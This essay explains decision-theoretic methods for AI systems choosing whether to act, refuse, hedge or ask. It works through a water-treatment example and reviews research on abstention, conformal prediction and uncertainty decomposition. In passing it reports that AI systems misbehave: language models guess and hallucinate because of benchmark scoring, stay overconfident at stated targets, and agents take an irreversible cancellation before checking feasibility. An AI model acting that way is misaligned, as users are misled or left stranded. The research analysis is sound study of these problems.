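# When probability estimates are not enough for an AI system to decide whether to act, refuse, hedge or ask

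## Four choices for an unsure system, and three kinds of not knowing

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that carry out tasks by calling software tools, now face this problem in practice. They can book travel, delete files or change the settings of an industrial plant, often without all the facts that affect the outcome. Designers usually have the system estimate how likely it is to be wrong and hold back when the estimate passes a threshold. They sometimes divide the uncertainty into a part due to chance (aleatoric) and a part due to missing knowledge (epistemic).

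That method covers only the possibilities in the system's model. If the situation involves something the model leaves out, the estimate may not rise. Policy analysts and engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Their answers include robust decision making, which tests plans against many possible futures, and info-gap theory, which measures how wrong a model can be before a choice fails. It is far from obvious that methods made for slow public decisions will work for a machine that may have only seconds to choose.

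### Acting, refusing, hedging and asking

A system that receives a request has four options. It can act, doing everything the user wants. It can refuse, leaving things as they are. It can hedge, which here means taking a partial, staged or reversible step instead of the full action (adding cautious words to an answer does not count). Or it can ask a person, a sensor or a database for information before going further. Refusing, hedging and asking are all forms of abstention, because each withholds the requested action.

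Every option has a drawback. Acting does the most harm when it is a mistake that nobody can undo. Refusing gives up whatever good the action would have done. Hedging gives up part of that good and keeps part of the danger, while asking takes somebody's time and may not produce a useful answer. A system that too readily does nothing when in doubt is therefore of little use.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, gives an example from travel booking. A user tells an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancel the flight, find that no suitable seat exists, and report that the rebooking failed. The traveler is left without a flight. Checking the available seats before cancelling would have taken almost no effort.

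The case also shows why abstention is harder for an agent than for a system that only answers questions. A wrong answer changes nothing in the world until somebody relies on it, whereas a cancelled reservation is gone. The agent may also discover the reason to hold back only after several steps. Liu and colleagues therefore score what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They don't count an agent as abstaining if it takes the critical action while voicing doubts, or if it silently stops halfway. They require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so a partial step earns no credit by itself. That rule is reasonable for a test, but in practice a partial step is often an important option.

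### Probability, loss and expected loss

A decision analyst needs probabilities and losses to compare the options. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly to expect a given state of the world. Over many similar cases, it matches the share in which that state occurs. A loss is a number that expresses how bad an option's result is in a given state, with larger numbers being worse. It can represent money, damage, delay or anything else the people concerned want to avoid.

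Expected loss combines the two. For each option, the analyst multiplies the loss in every state by the probability of that state and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected loss}(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,L(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $s$ is a state, $p(s)$ is the state's probability and $L(a,s)$ is the loss from taking $a$ in $s$. The usual rule picks the option with the lowest total.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight uses the example of champagne making, where some bottles always burst. Suppose that 4 bottles in 100 burst and that each is worth $10. The expected loss with ordinary glass is 0.04 × $10, or 40 cents a bottle. If stronger glass costs 25 cents more per bottle and lets only 1 in 100 burst, the expected cost is 25 cents plus 0.01 × $10, or 35 cents, so the stronger glass is slightly the better buy. It hardly matters that nobody knows which bottles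 will burst, because, as Knight points out, a known and steady proportion of breakages is a cost of production, like labor. Fire insurance also turns uncertain losses into a steady cost for homeowners, by pooling many houses.

Even critics of formal decision analysis accept it where its assumptions hold. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the research organization RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) grant that it is then the only logically consistent basis for a choice. They think it makes sense when there is a solid basis both for limiting the number of reasonable alternatives and for estimating their probabilities. These requirements are separate, since a chooser can have a complete list of what might happen but no sound probabilities for it, or precise probabilities for an incomplete list.

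### Known odds, disputed odds and missing possibilities

A fair die and a large set of fire insurance policies meet both requirements well enough. The chance of a six follows from the die's symmetry, and the chance of a fire comes from records of many buildings. Knight proposed using "risk" only for measurable uncertainty like this, and "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure.

Knight's main example of unmeasurable uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer knows that the extra output might sell or the new machines might stand idle, but has no set of cases similar enough to yield a frequency. The manufacturer will still form an opinion about how likely the plan is to succeed, and Knight stresses that people act on such opinions all the time. He only denies that this estimate is a probability in the same sense as the die's. He also admits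 that the difference is one of degree, since no case is wholly unlike every other.

Suppose two people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while the other has counted them and found equal numbers. Both will put the chance of red at 50%. The first does so because, as Knight concedes, someone forced to bet in ignorance has to treat the colors as equally likely. The figure alone doesn't show that only the second person has evidence for it.

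A different problem arises when a possibility is missing from the list. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) approvingly quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have discussed the probability of its invention, however much data they had about sledges, because describing the event precisely enough to give it a probability would already have meant inventing the wheel.

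A popular vocabulary for these distinctions comes from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, who in 2002 separated "known unknowns", the things we know we do not know, from "unknown unknowns", the things we do not know we do not know. Writers draw the line in different places. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on severe uncertainty (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022), counts as known unknowns only what probability can measure. It illustrates unknown unknowns with John Maynard Keynes, who held that the prospect of a European war is uncertain in his sense but roulette is not. But Keynes knew such a war was possible and lacked only a basis for calculating its probability, so it fits Rumsfeld's description of a known unknown. Lehman and colleagues similarly equate Knight's uncertainty with unknown unknowns, although Knight's manufacturer knows what might go wrong.

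It is better to keep the two apart because they call for different remedies. Someone who doubts a probability can collect more data or use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone whose list is incomplete needs a longer list, or a choice that does tolerably well even if the list stays incomplete. The distinction also helps with an objection from Milton Friedman, who rejected Knight's division between risk and uncertainty because we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. His objection is strong in the factory example, since a manufacturer who invests is in effect betting at some odds. It is much weaker when nobody has conceived of the event.

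The useful term for an AI system is unmodeled novelty, meaning a state, outcome or causal link that matters to the decision but is absent from the model used to decide. What counts as novel therefore depends on the model. A fault may be missing from the software that runs a plant but familiar to an engineer, which is one reason why asking can be worthwhile.

### What "deep uncertainty" covers

Lempert and colleagues supplied the definition that most later work on these questions starts from. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

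1. the right conceptual models of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the organization's current introduction to the field, still uses nearly the same wording.

The definition excludes cases with known odds, provided that the parties also agree on the model and on what they value. The clause on probability distributions covers Knight's manufacturer and anyone else who has a list of possibilities but no agreed odds. The clause on models covers missing possibilities, since a model that lacks a decisive factor is not the right one. Lempert and colleagues clearly intend this, because they warn that factors hard to imagine today may dominate the long-term future, and that no finite model can contain all the richness of the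 actual world. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* makes this easier to see by restating the definition to include disagreement over "the system and its boundaries", meaning what belongs in the model.

The definition covers missing possibilities but does not supply a method for finding them. Analysts who work in this tradition build large collections of possible futures, and Lempert and colleagues hope that such a collection will be wide-ranging and include one close enough to what actually happens. The definition is also meant for analysts and stakeholders, who can at least suspect that their model is wrong and argue about it. A lone agent with a single model has nobody to disagree with unless it asks someone.

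### A water-treatment works

We can compare the methods using one example. An AI agent runs a water-treatment works and has a standing instruction to flush the lines. It sees an unfamiliar pattern in its sensor readings. The cause may be ordinary deposits in the pipes, which flushing clears (state 1), or a known valve fault, which flushing makes worse (state 2). It may also be a contaminant that is missing from the agent's model and that flushing will spread (state 3).

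Losses are in arbitrary units, with 0 for the best result, fouled lines that the agent flushes at once.

| Option | State 1: ordinary fouling | State 2: known valve fault | State 3: contaminant missing from the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Act (flush all the lines) | 0 | 100 | 1000 |
| Refuse (flush nothing) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hedge (flush one line in ten) | 4 | 30 | 100 |
| Ask an engineer who recognizes the problem | 3 | 13 | 13 |
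| *Agent's probability for the state* | *98%* | *2%* | *none* |

Refusing has a loss of 10 in every state because the lines stand idle until staff arrive. This assumes that idleness is safe, which it would not be at a works whose shutdown left a town without water. Hedging has a loss of 4 under fouling, since most of the lines stay dirty for a while. With the valve fault its loss is 30, more than a tenth of the full loss, assuming that opening even a few lines damages the valve somewhat. With the contaminant it is exactly a tenth of the full loss. Asking has a loss of 3 for the engineer's time and the delay. The engineer then tells the agent to flush if the trouble is fouling, which adds nothing, and otherwise to leave the lines alone, which adds the 10 for idleness.

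The example is invented but plausible, since software already sets the controls of at least one small plant. ORNL, a US national laboratory, created a "digital twin", a computer model that controls the settings of a pilot water-purification plant in California and prompts it to alter flows as electricity prices change.

The contaminant also has a precedent. The Committee on Toxicity's *Subgroup Report on the Lowermoor Water Pollution Incident* (2013), by expert advisers to the British government, describes how in July 1988 a relief tanker driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminum sulfate solution into the wrong tank at an unmanned water treatment works in Cornwall. The chemical was familiar. The works added it to raw water every day to make suspended dirt clump together, and settling tanks and sand filters then removed the clumps. The driver's load took a new route, into a tank beyond the filters,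 just before the reservoir of finished water.

The works at Lowermoor also had an unreliable lime pump, which masked the problem, according to Marsh (2023) in *Public Water Supply Contamination*, an engineer's summary of the incident. Lime makes water less acidic and aluminum sulfate makes it more acidic, so a failing lime pump and a misplaced load of aluminum sulfate both lead to more acidic readings. Marsh lists inadequate assessment of the risk of chemical overdosing among the root causes. According to the Committee on Toxicity, the polluted water reached an estimated 20,000 people, and flushing the pipes to clear it stirred up old deposits of iron and manganese, which contaminated the supply further. Flushing was a response to the pollution at Lowermoor, whereas it spreads the pollution in the invented works, but the side effect shows that a routine remedy can do damage when the situation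 is not routine.

In the invented works, the agent's 2% for the valve fault counts as a risk in Knight's sense if it comes from long records of the same valves in the same use. If the operators had replaced the valves last month, the engineers might disagree about whether the old records still applied, and the fault would be a listed possibility without an agreed probability. The contaminant is unmodeled novelty. It has no probability because the model has no entry for it, and the 98% for fouling is what remains after the valve fault. A sum over the model's states treats a missing state exactly like one with a probability of zero, even though omitting contamination is different from judging it very unlikely. The agent's own version of the table ends at the valve fault, so it doesn't include the 1000 that a reader sees in the last column.

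## Abstaining when the estimated chance of error is too high

The agent at the water-treatment works has a probability for each of the two states it knows about, and a loss for each option in each state. The usual method needs only these probabilities and losses to set the threshold at which the agent abstains.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the threshold for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, and described how errors trade off against refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a correct action costs nothing, a mistaken one costs $C_e$, and refusing costs $C_r$ whatever the truth turns out to be. If the chance of a mistake is $p$, the expected loss is $pC_e$ for acting and $C_r$ for refusing. Refusing is therefore better when

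$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

At the works, the mistake is to flush the lines when a valve is faulty (state 2), so $p$ is the probability of that fault. Refusing carries a loss of 10 and the mistake a loss of 100, so the agent should flush if $p$ is below 0.10 and refuse if it is above. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If the damage to the valve were ten times as bad, the threshold would drop to 0.01, and an agent that estimated a 2% chance of the fault would refuse.

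*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to a program that chooses between two labels. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the program gives the likelier label when its probability exceeds 0.8, and otherwise refuses. The program can follow the rule without an exact probability, since it would make the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), however, argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that it requires penalties that are usually unknown. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors. These positions are compatible because an error in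 a probability does harm only if it moves a case across the threshold, and a small error can do that only when the case is already close to it.

### Adding hedging and asking

The works offers two more options, hedging and asking. Hedging has an expected loss of $4(1-p) + 30p$, or $4 + 26p$, and asking has an expected loss of $3(1-p) + 13p$, or $3 + 10p$.

| Option | Expected loss | $p$ = 0.02 | $p$ = 0.05 | $p$ = 0.20 | $p$ = 0.80 |
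|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Act | $100p$ | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Ask | $3 + 10p$ | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Hedge | $4 + 26p$ | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 24.8 |
| Refuse | $10$ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking when $100p < 3 + 10p$, or $p$ is below 0.033. Asking has a lower expected loss than refusing when $3 + 10p < 10$, or $p$ is below 0.70. With an engineer available, the agent should therefore act below 0.033, ask between 0.033 and 0.70, and refuse above 0.70. It should never hedge, because asking has a lower loss in both states. If no engineer is on call, the agent should act below 0.054, hedge between 0.054 and 0.23, and refuse above 0.23. Chow's threshold of 0.10 is not a cutoff in either case, because it compares only acting with refusing. An agent that used it with an engineer on call would flush at $p$ = 0.05, for an expected loss of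 5.0, compared with 3.5 for asking.

At the agent's own estimate of 2%, acting has the lowest expected loss, and the agent flushes the lines.

The value of perfect information also shows why the agent does not ask. This is the amount by which the expected loss would fall if the agent could learn the true state, at no loss, before choosing. The agent would then flush in the 98% of cases with ordinary fouling, at no loss, and leave the lines alone in the other 2%, at a loss of 10, so the expected loss would be 0.2. Without the information it is 2.0, so the information is worth 1.8, which is less than the loss of 3 from asking the engineer.

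The value of asking rises to 3 at $p$ = 0.033 and peaks at about 7.7 when $p$ is 0.23, where hedging and refusing look equally good. It falls below 3 again past $p$ = 0.70, where the agent is so confident of a fault that an answer would seldom change what it does. The agent's decision not to ask is fairly sensitive to the estimated chance of a valve fault, because asking would be the better choice if the true chance were just 3.4% instead of 2%.

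### Confidence targets for language models

Chow's rule also helps explain why language models so often guess. Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Refusing and answering wrongly therefore both lose one point relative to a correct answer, so the ratio is 1 and the model should refuse only if it is certain to be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a main reason models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

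Their remedy is to write a confidence target into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If $q$ is the model's chance of being right, answering has a positive expected score when

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $q > t$. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, which is a slip.) This is Chow's rule with the costs stated openly. The choice between flushing and refusing at the works is the same as a question with a target of 0.9: compared with refusing, a correct flush gains 10 and a mistaken one loses 90, nine times as much.

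Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with one point subtracted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. When the instructions stated that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed as well and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

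The researchers then gave the stated targets to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. The experiment used default settings, and these models have since had successors. Still, it shows that a model can abstain more when the target rises while its confidence remains too high for the threshold to work as intended.

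A stated target also treats all mistakes alike. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude, and that real users rarely specify a threshold. A penalty of 9 suits a mistaken flush with a faulty valve, but the penalty should be 99 with the contaminant. People can only write that higher penalty into the instructions if they have thought of the contaminant.

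### Selective prediction

Designers who cannot put numbers on the consequences often set the threshold from past cases. In selective prediction, a program answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the two main measures of such a program, the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. A designer can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible within that limit, or fix the share of cases answered and minimize the errors. For example, to answer 80% of cases, the designer computes scores for cases kept out of training and sets the threshold so that a fifth of the scores fall below it.

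The score only has to rank cases from most to least likely to be correct, so it need not be a probability. A language model's stated confidence is an unreliable basis for this ranking. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that stated confidence is usually somewhat lower for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, but often still high. For one DeepSeek configuration, average stated confidence was nearly identical for hallucinated and correct answers.

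Comparisons between systems only make sense at equal answer rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the first answers under 5% of all questions correctly and the second 72%. Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident answers.

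Zhang and colleagues use this point to reexamine methods that train a model to say "I don't know" by itself. Suppose a model would get 30 of 100 questions wrong, and it withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. That leaves 14 errors in 80 answers, or 17.5%. If training also corrects four of those errors, the rate falls to 12.5%, although the model has become no better at spotting its mistakes. They found a similar pattern in TruthRL, a leading method of this kind. About 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. An ordinary cutoff did equally well when it used a score based on how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, and TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers.

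They therefore trained models purely for accuracy and used a separate confidence cutoff to decide when to abstain. Their main confidence score came from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They tested this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 14.2% when it answered 78% of them, compared with 15.4% for TruthRL and 18.1% for the same kind of cutoff without the accuracy training.

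The new method is only slightly better than TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, but did slightly worse on average on the two models other than Qwen3-8B. Its clearer advantage is that an operator can adjust the cutoff, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often it answered. The method offers no guarantee about errors on new questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests on agents to future work.

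### Deferring to a person

A withheld answer is often of little use to the person who needed it. In learning to defer, the system instead passes the case to a human expert, using a rule that the designers train on cases the expert has also judged. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the objective as the sum of the machine's losses on the cases it keeps and the human's losses on the rest. The human's loss can be positive even when the judgment is correct, because the expert's time costs something, like the engineer's fee of 3 at the works.

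Unlike refusing, deferring requires the system to estimate the expert's chance of error as well as its own. Handing over a case that is hard for the machine achieves little if it is hard for the expert too, but a doctor, for example, may have test results that the program never received. The example of the works assumes that the engineer always recognizes the problem. If the engineer instead misses one valve fault in five and tells the agent to flush, asking has a loss of 31 under the fault, and the range in which it is the best option shrinks from 0.033–0.70 to 0.042–0.25. Most of the change is at the upper end, where a mistaken go-ahead adds more to the expected loss.

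The model may also need different training. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite work showing that a model trained to do well on every case can work poorly with an expert, because part of its training went toward cases that the expert will end up handling.

### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees a limit on how many errors to expect on new cases. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. The user chooses in advance how often the set must contain the correct answer.

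Suppose the operators of the works have records of 99 past alarms with known causes. For each alarm, they compute a score for how poorly the model predicted the true cause, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a cutoff. When a new alarm arrives, the set includes every cause whose score is at or below this cutoff. The agent flushes if the set contains only fouling and asks if it contains both causes.

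The set will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. If the new alarm is the same sort of case as the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. With $n$ past cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, with the position rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

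The argument depends on exchangeability: every ordering of the old and new cases must be equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. Conformal coverage, the share of sets that contain the truth, is also an average over all cases, and it may be much lower among the cases on which the agent acts. At 90% coverage, the sets for 100 out of 1,000 alarms can miss the truth. If the agent acts on 500 alarms and these include all 100 misses, a fifth of its actions are mistakes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that ordinary acceptance cutoffs do not generally control the error rate among accepted answers.

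In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to directly control the error rate among accepted answers. With a target of 10%, each correct answer that the system accepts lowers a running total by 0.1 and each accepted error raises it by 0.9, so nine correct answers offset one mistake. An earlier method chose the loosest cutoff at which the total on past cases was low enough. But the total moves up and down as the cutoff loosens, so the loosest passing cutoff may have passed by luck. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which the earlier method's true error rate exceeds the target.

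Their own method starts from a stricter cutoff with a certified safety margin and loosens it only slightly. If it cannot certify any cutoff, the system abstains on everything. This caution means the system can answer fewer questions than the error target would allow. For example, a model might answer 40% of questions at the starting cutoff, with a 5% error rate against a target of 10%. With 1,000 past cases, the less conservative of their two formulas loosens the cutoff to include at most 20 more of those cases, which raises the answer rate by about two percentage points. The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of past cases, and the formulas assume that old and new cases are independent draws from the same source.

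### When new cases differ from the old ones

Suppose the operators replace the valves, and the new ones give milder readings when they fail. The model then mistakes more faults for fouling, and the sets miss the true cause more than one time in ten. The operators can't tell from the old alarms how much more often. Researchers have developed partial remedies, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points to methods that relax exchangeability or give some past cases more weight than others. Reweighting can work well if someone knows how the mix of cases has changed and the records include some cases that resemble the new ones.

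Conformal prediction does not help with a cause that is missing from both the records and the list of possible answers. If 5% of new alarms came from contaminants and the rest behaved as before, overall coverage would fall only from 90% to 85.5%, but the sets would miss the true cause in every contaminant alarm. Sometimes a set would be empty because neither known cause fitted, which would be a useful warning. But if a contaminant produced readings like those of ordinary deposits, the set would contain only fouling, and the agent would flush.

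Scores meant to detect unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe a common method in which the designer computes such a score on familiar cases and places the cutoff at the 95th percentile. The system then refuses any input that scores as more unfamiliar than the cutoff, including 5% of familiar cases. The designer therefore knows how many familiar cases the system will refuse, but not how many unfamiliar ones it will catch, because the cutoff was chosen using only familiar cases.

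All these methods depend on new cases resembling the ones that designers used to set the threshold, train the deferral rule or check the model's confidence. At the works, 2% may be an excellent estimate of how often a valve fault causes such alarms. But if the contaminant is in the pipes and the estimate stays at 2%, the agent still calculates an expected loss of 2.0 for flushing, which is less than the loss of 3 for consulting the engineer. It therefore flushes, and the actual loss is 1000.

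## Splitting uncertainty into chance and ignorance

The agent's 2% for a valve fault could have arisen in two ways. The works may have decades of records in which one such alarm in fifty came from a bad valve. Or the records may be thin, so that some models that fit them give a chance of zero and others give 4%. Designers who want the system to respond differently to the two cases split its uncertainty into an aleatoric part (chance) and an epistemic part (ignorance). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, survey attempts to do this and link the interest in it to practical applications and their safety requirements.

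### Entropy and disagreement

The standard split, which Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out before criticizing it, uses entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possible answers. For a yes/no question where the probability of "yes" is $p$, the entropy in bits is

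$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when either answer is certain. At the agent's 2% it is 0.14 bits. The split is then

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a set of sensor readings, $y$ is the unknown answer, and $D$ is the training data. $\theta$ is one possible setting of the model's internal parameters, and $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ is the probability the model gives each answer under that setting. $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over the settings that remain plausible after training. The first term on the right is the expected conditional entropy, the average entropy that would remain if the setting were known. $I$ is the mutual information,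 the average amount by which learning the right setting would lower the entropy of the answer.

Nobody can average over every plausible setting of a large network, so designers often train a handful of networks from different random starting points and treat this "ensemble" as a sample of the plausible settings. They calculate the total uncertainty by averaging the members' probabilities and taking the entropy of the result. They calculate the aleatoric part by averaging the members' individual entropies. The epistemic part is the difference, which is above zero only if the members disagree.

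| Probability of "yes" from each member | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 from every member | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If two members both give 0.5, both outputs describe a coin toss, so the full bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 0 and the other 1, both outputs are certain and one must be wrong, so the full bit is epistemic. If every member gives 0.99, the total is only 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero. These values would be the same even if the right answer were "no", because the calculation uses only the members' outputs.

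### Using the split to choose a response

The usual advice is to gather more data when the uncertainty is epistemic and to refuse or hedge when it is aleatoric, because more data can reduce only the epistemic kind. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed rule for programs that classify text. The program would decide when both kinds are low, collect more data when only the epistemic kind is high, call in a human reviewer when only the aleatoric kind is high, and abstain when both are high.

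Their example is a restaurant review containing the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A program might put the chance that this is praise at 60% because it has seen few phrases like "I suppose", in which case more examples would help. Or the sentence may be so ambivalent that careful readers would disagree about it, and more examples would not settle it.

None of this affects a choice made purely by expected loss. At the works, the expected loss of each option depends only on the overall probability of a fault. Flushing has an expected loss of 2.0 whether two ensemble members both give 2% or one gives 0% and the other 4%.

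The advice can conflict with expected loss. Suppose every member gives 5%. All the uncertainty is then aleatoric, so the advice is to refuse, with an expected loss of 10.0, or hedge, with 5.3. But asking the engineer has an expected loss of only 3.5, because the engineer can inspect this particular valve, while more records of old alarms would not change the 5%. The opposite mistake is possible when the members disagree, because more training data might settle the matter next month, too late for an alarm that needs a response now.

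### Chance relative to a model

The trouble with the 5% comes from calling uncertainty "irreducible" without specifying what might reduce it. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The same uncertainty is aleatoric in a model without those measurements and epistemic in a model that includes them. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that designers can reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features. For example, if valve faults at the works occurred only at low pressure, adding a pressure gauge would replace the flat 5% with an estimate near zero on most days and a much higher one on a few.

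*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore describes the boundary between chance and ignorance as the analyst's choice of where to stop refining a model. It also adds a third category for uncertainty outside the model's frame, such as the uncertainty about the contaminant.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that the two categories don't cover everything even inside a model. Suppose a valve controller can be wired in two ways that behave identically in normal running but differently during a flush. The wiring is fixed, so uncertainty about it is not chance. Yet no amount of data from normal running will show which wiring the plant has, while one look inside the cabinet will. The proof constructs a case of this kind with a full bit of uncertainty. Therefore, no definition can make the epistemic part equal the mutual information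 and also make it the part that vanishes with more training data. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends partly on which observations are available.

This matters for an agent that can talk to people. A user who asks for a flight to Portland may mean Oregon or Maine. Past bookings may never show which one this user means, but the agent can find out by asking. In *Position*, a paper on language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the two categories are too limited for such open and interactive settings.

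### Deriving uncertainty from the decision's own loss

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for too many different quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the average entropy of the current ensemble members, all of which can differ. They use "epistemic" for the entropy of the model's parameters, the mutual information, and the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the entropy of the prediction.

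The epistemic uncertainty given by the formula can differ greatly from the uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Their total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit, which the formula divides into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Repeated tosses would eventually remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits is an average over what the person currently believes, so it can be badly wrong for the actual coin.

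Their alternative starts from the decision. Let $z$ be the unknown fact, $p_n(z)$ the system's beliefs about it after $n$ training observations, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from action $a$. The best action under those beliefs is the $a_n^*$ with the lowest expected loss, and the uncertainty is simply the expected loss of taking it:

$$h[p_n(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}\big[\ell(a_n^*,z)\big]$$

At the works, the best action at 2% is to flush, so the uncertainty is 2.0. Of that, 0.2 would remain even if the agent knew the true state. The other 1.8 is avoidable and is the value of perfect information.

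Entropy is the right measure when the task is to state a probability and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Variance is the right measure when the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error. Neither fits the agent's decision at the works. Entropy is 0.78 bits whether the chance of a fault is 23% or 77%. But with no engineer on call, the avoidable part of the expected loss is 7.7 at 23%, where the agent has no good option, and 2.3 at 77%, where refusing is clearly best.

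Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but they make the division depend on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting new data. The reducible part is the amount by which $h$ would fall, on average, after unlimited data from that policy. Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount. If the system updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability, this estimate equals the expected value of sample information, a quantity from classical decision analysis. The comparison between the value of the engineer's answer and the loss of 3 for asking used the same kind of calculation.

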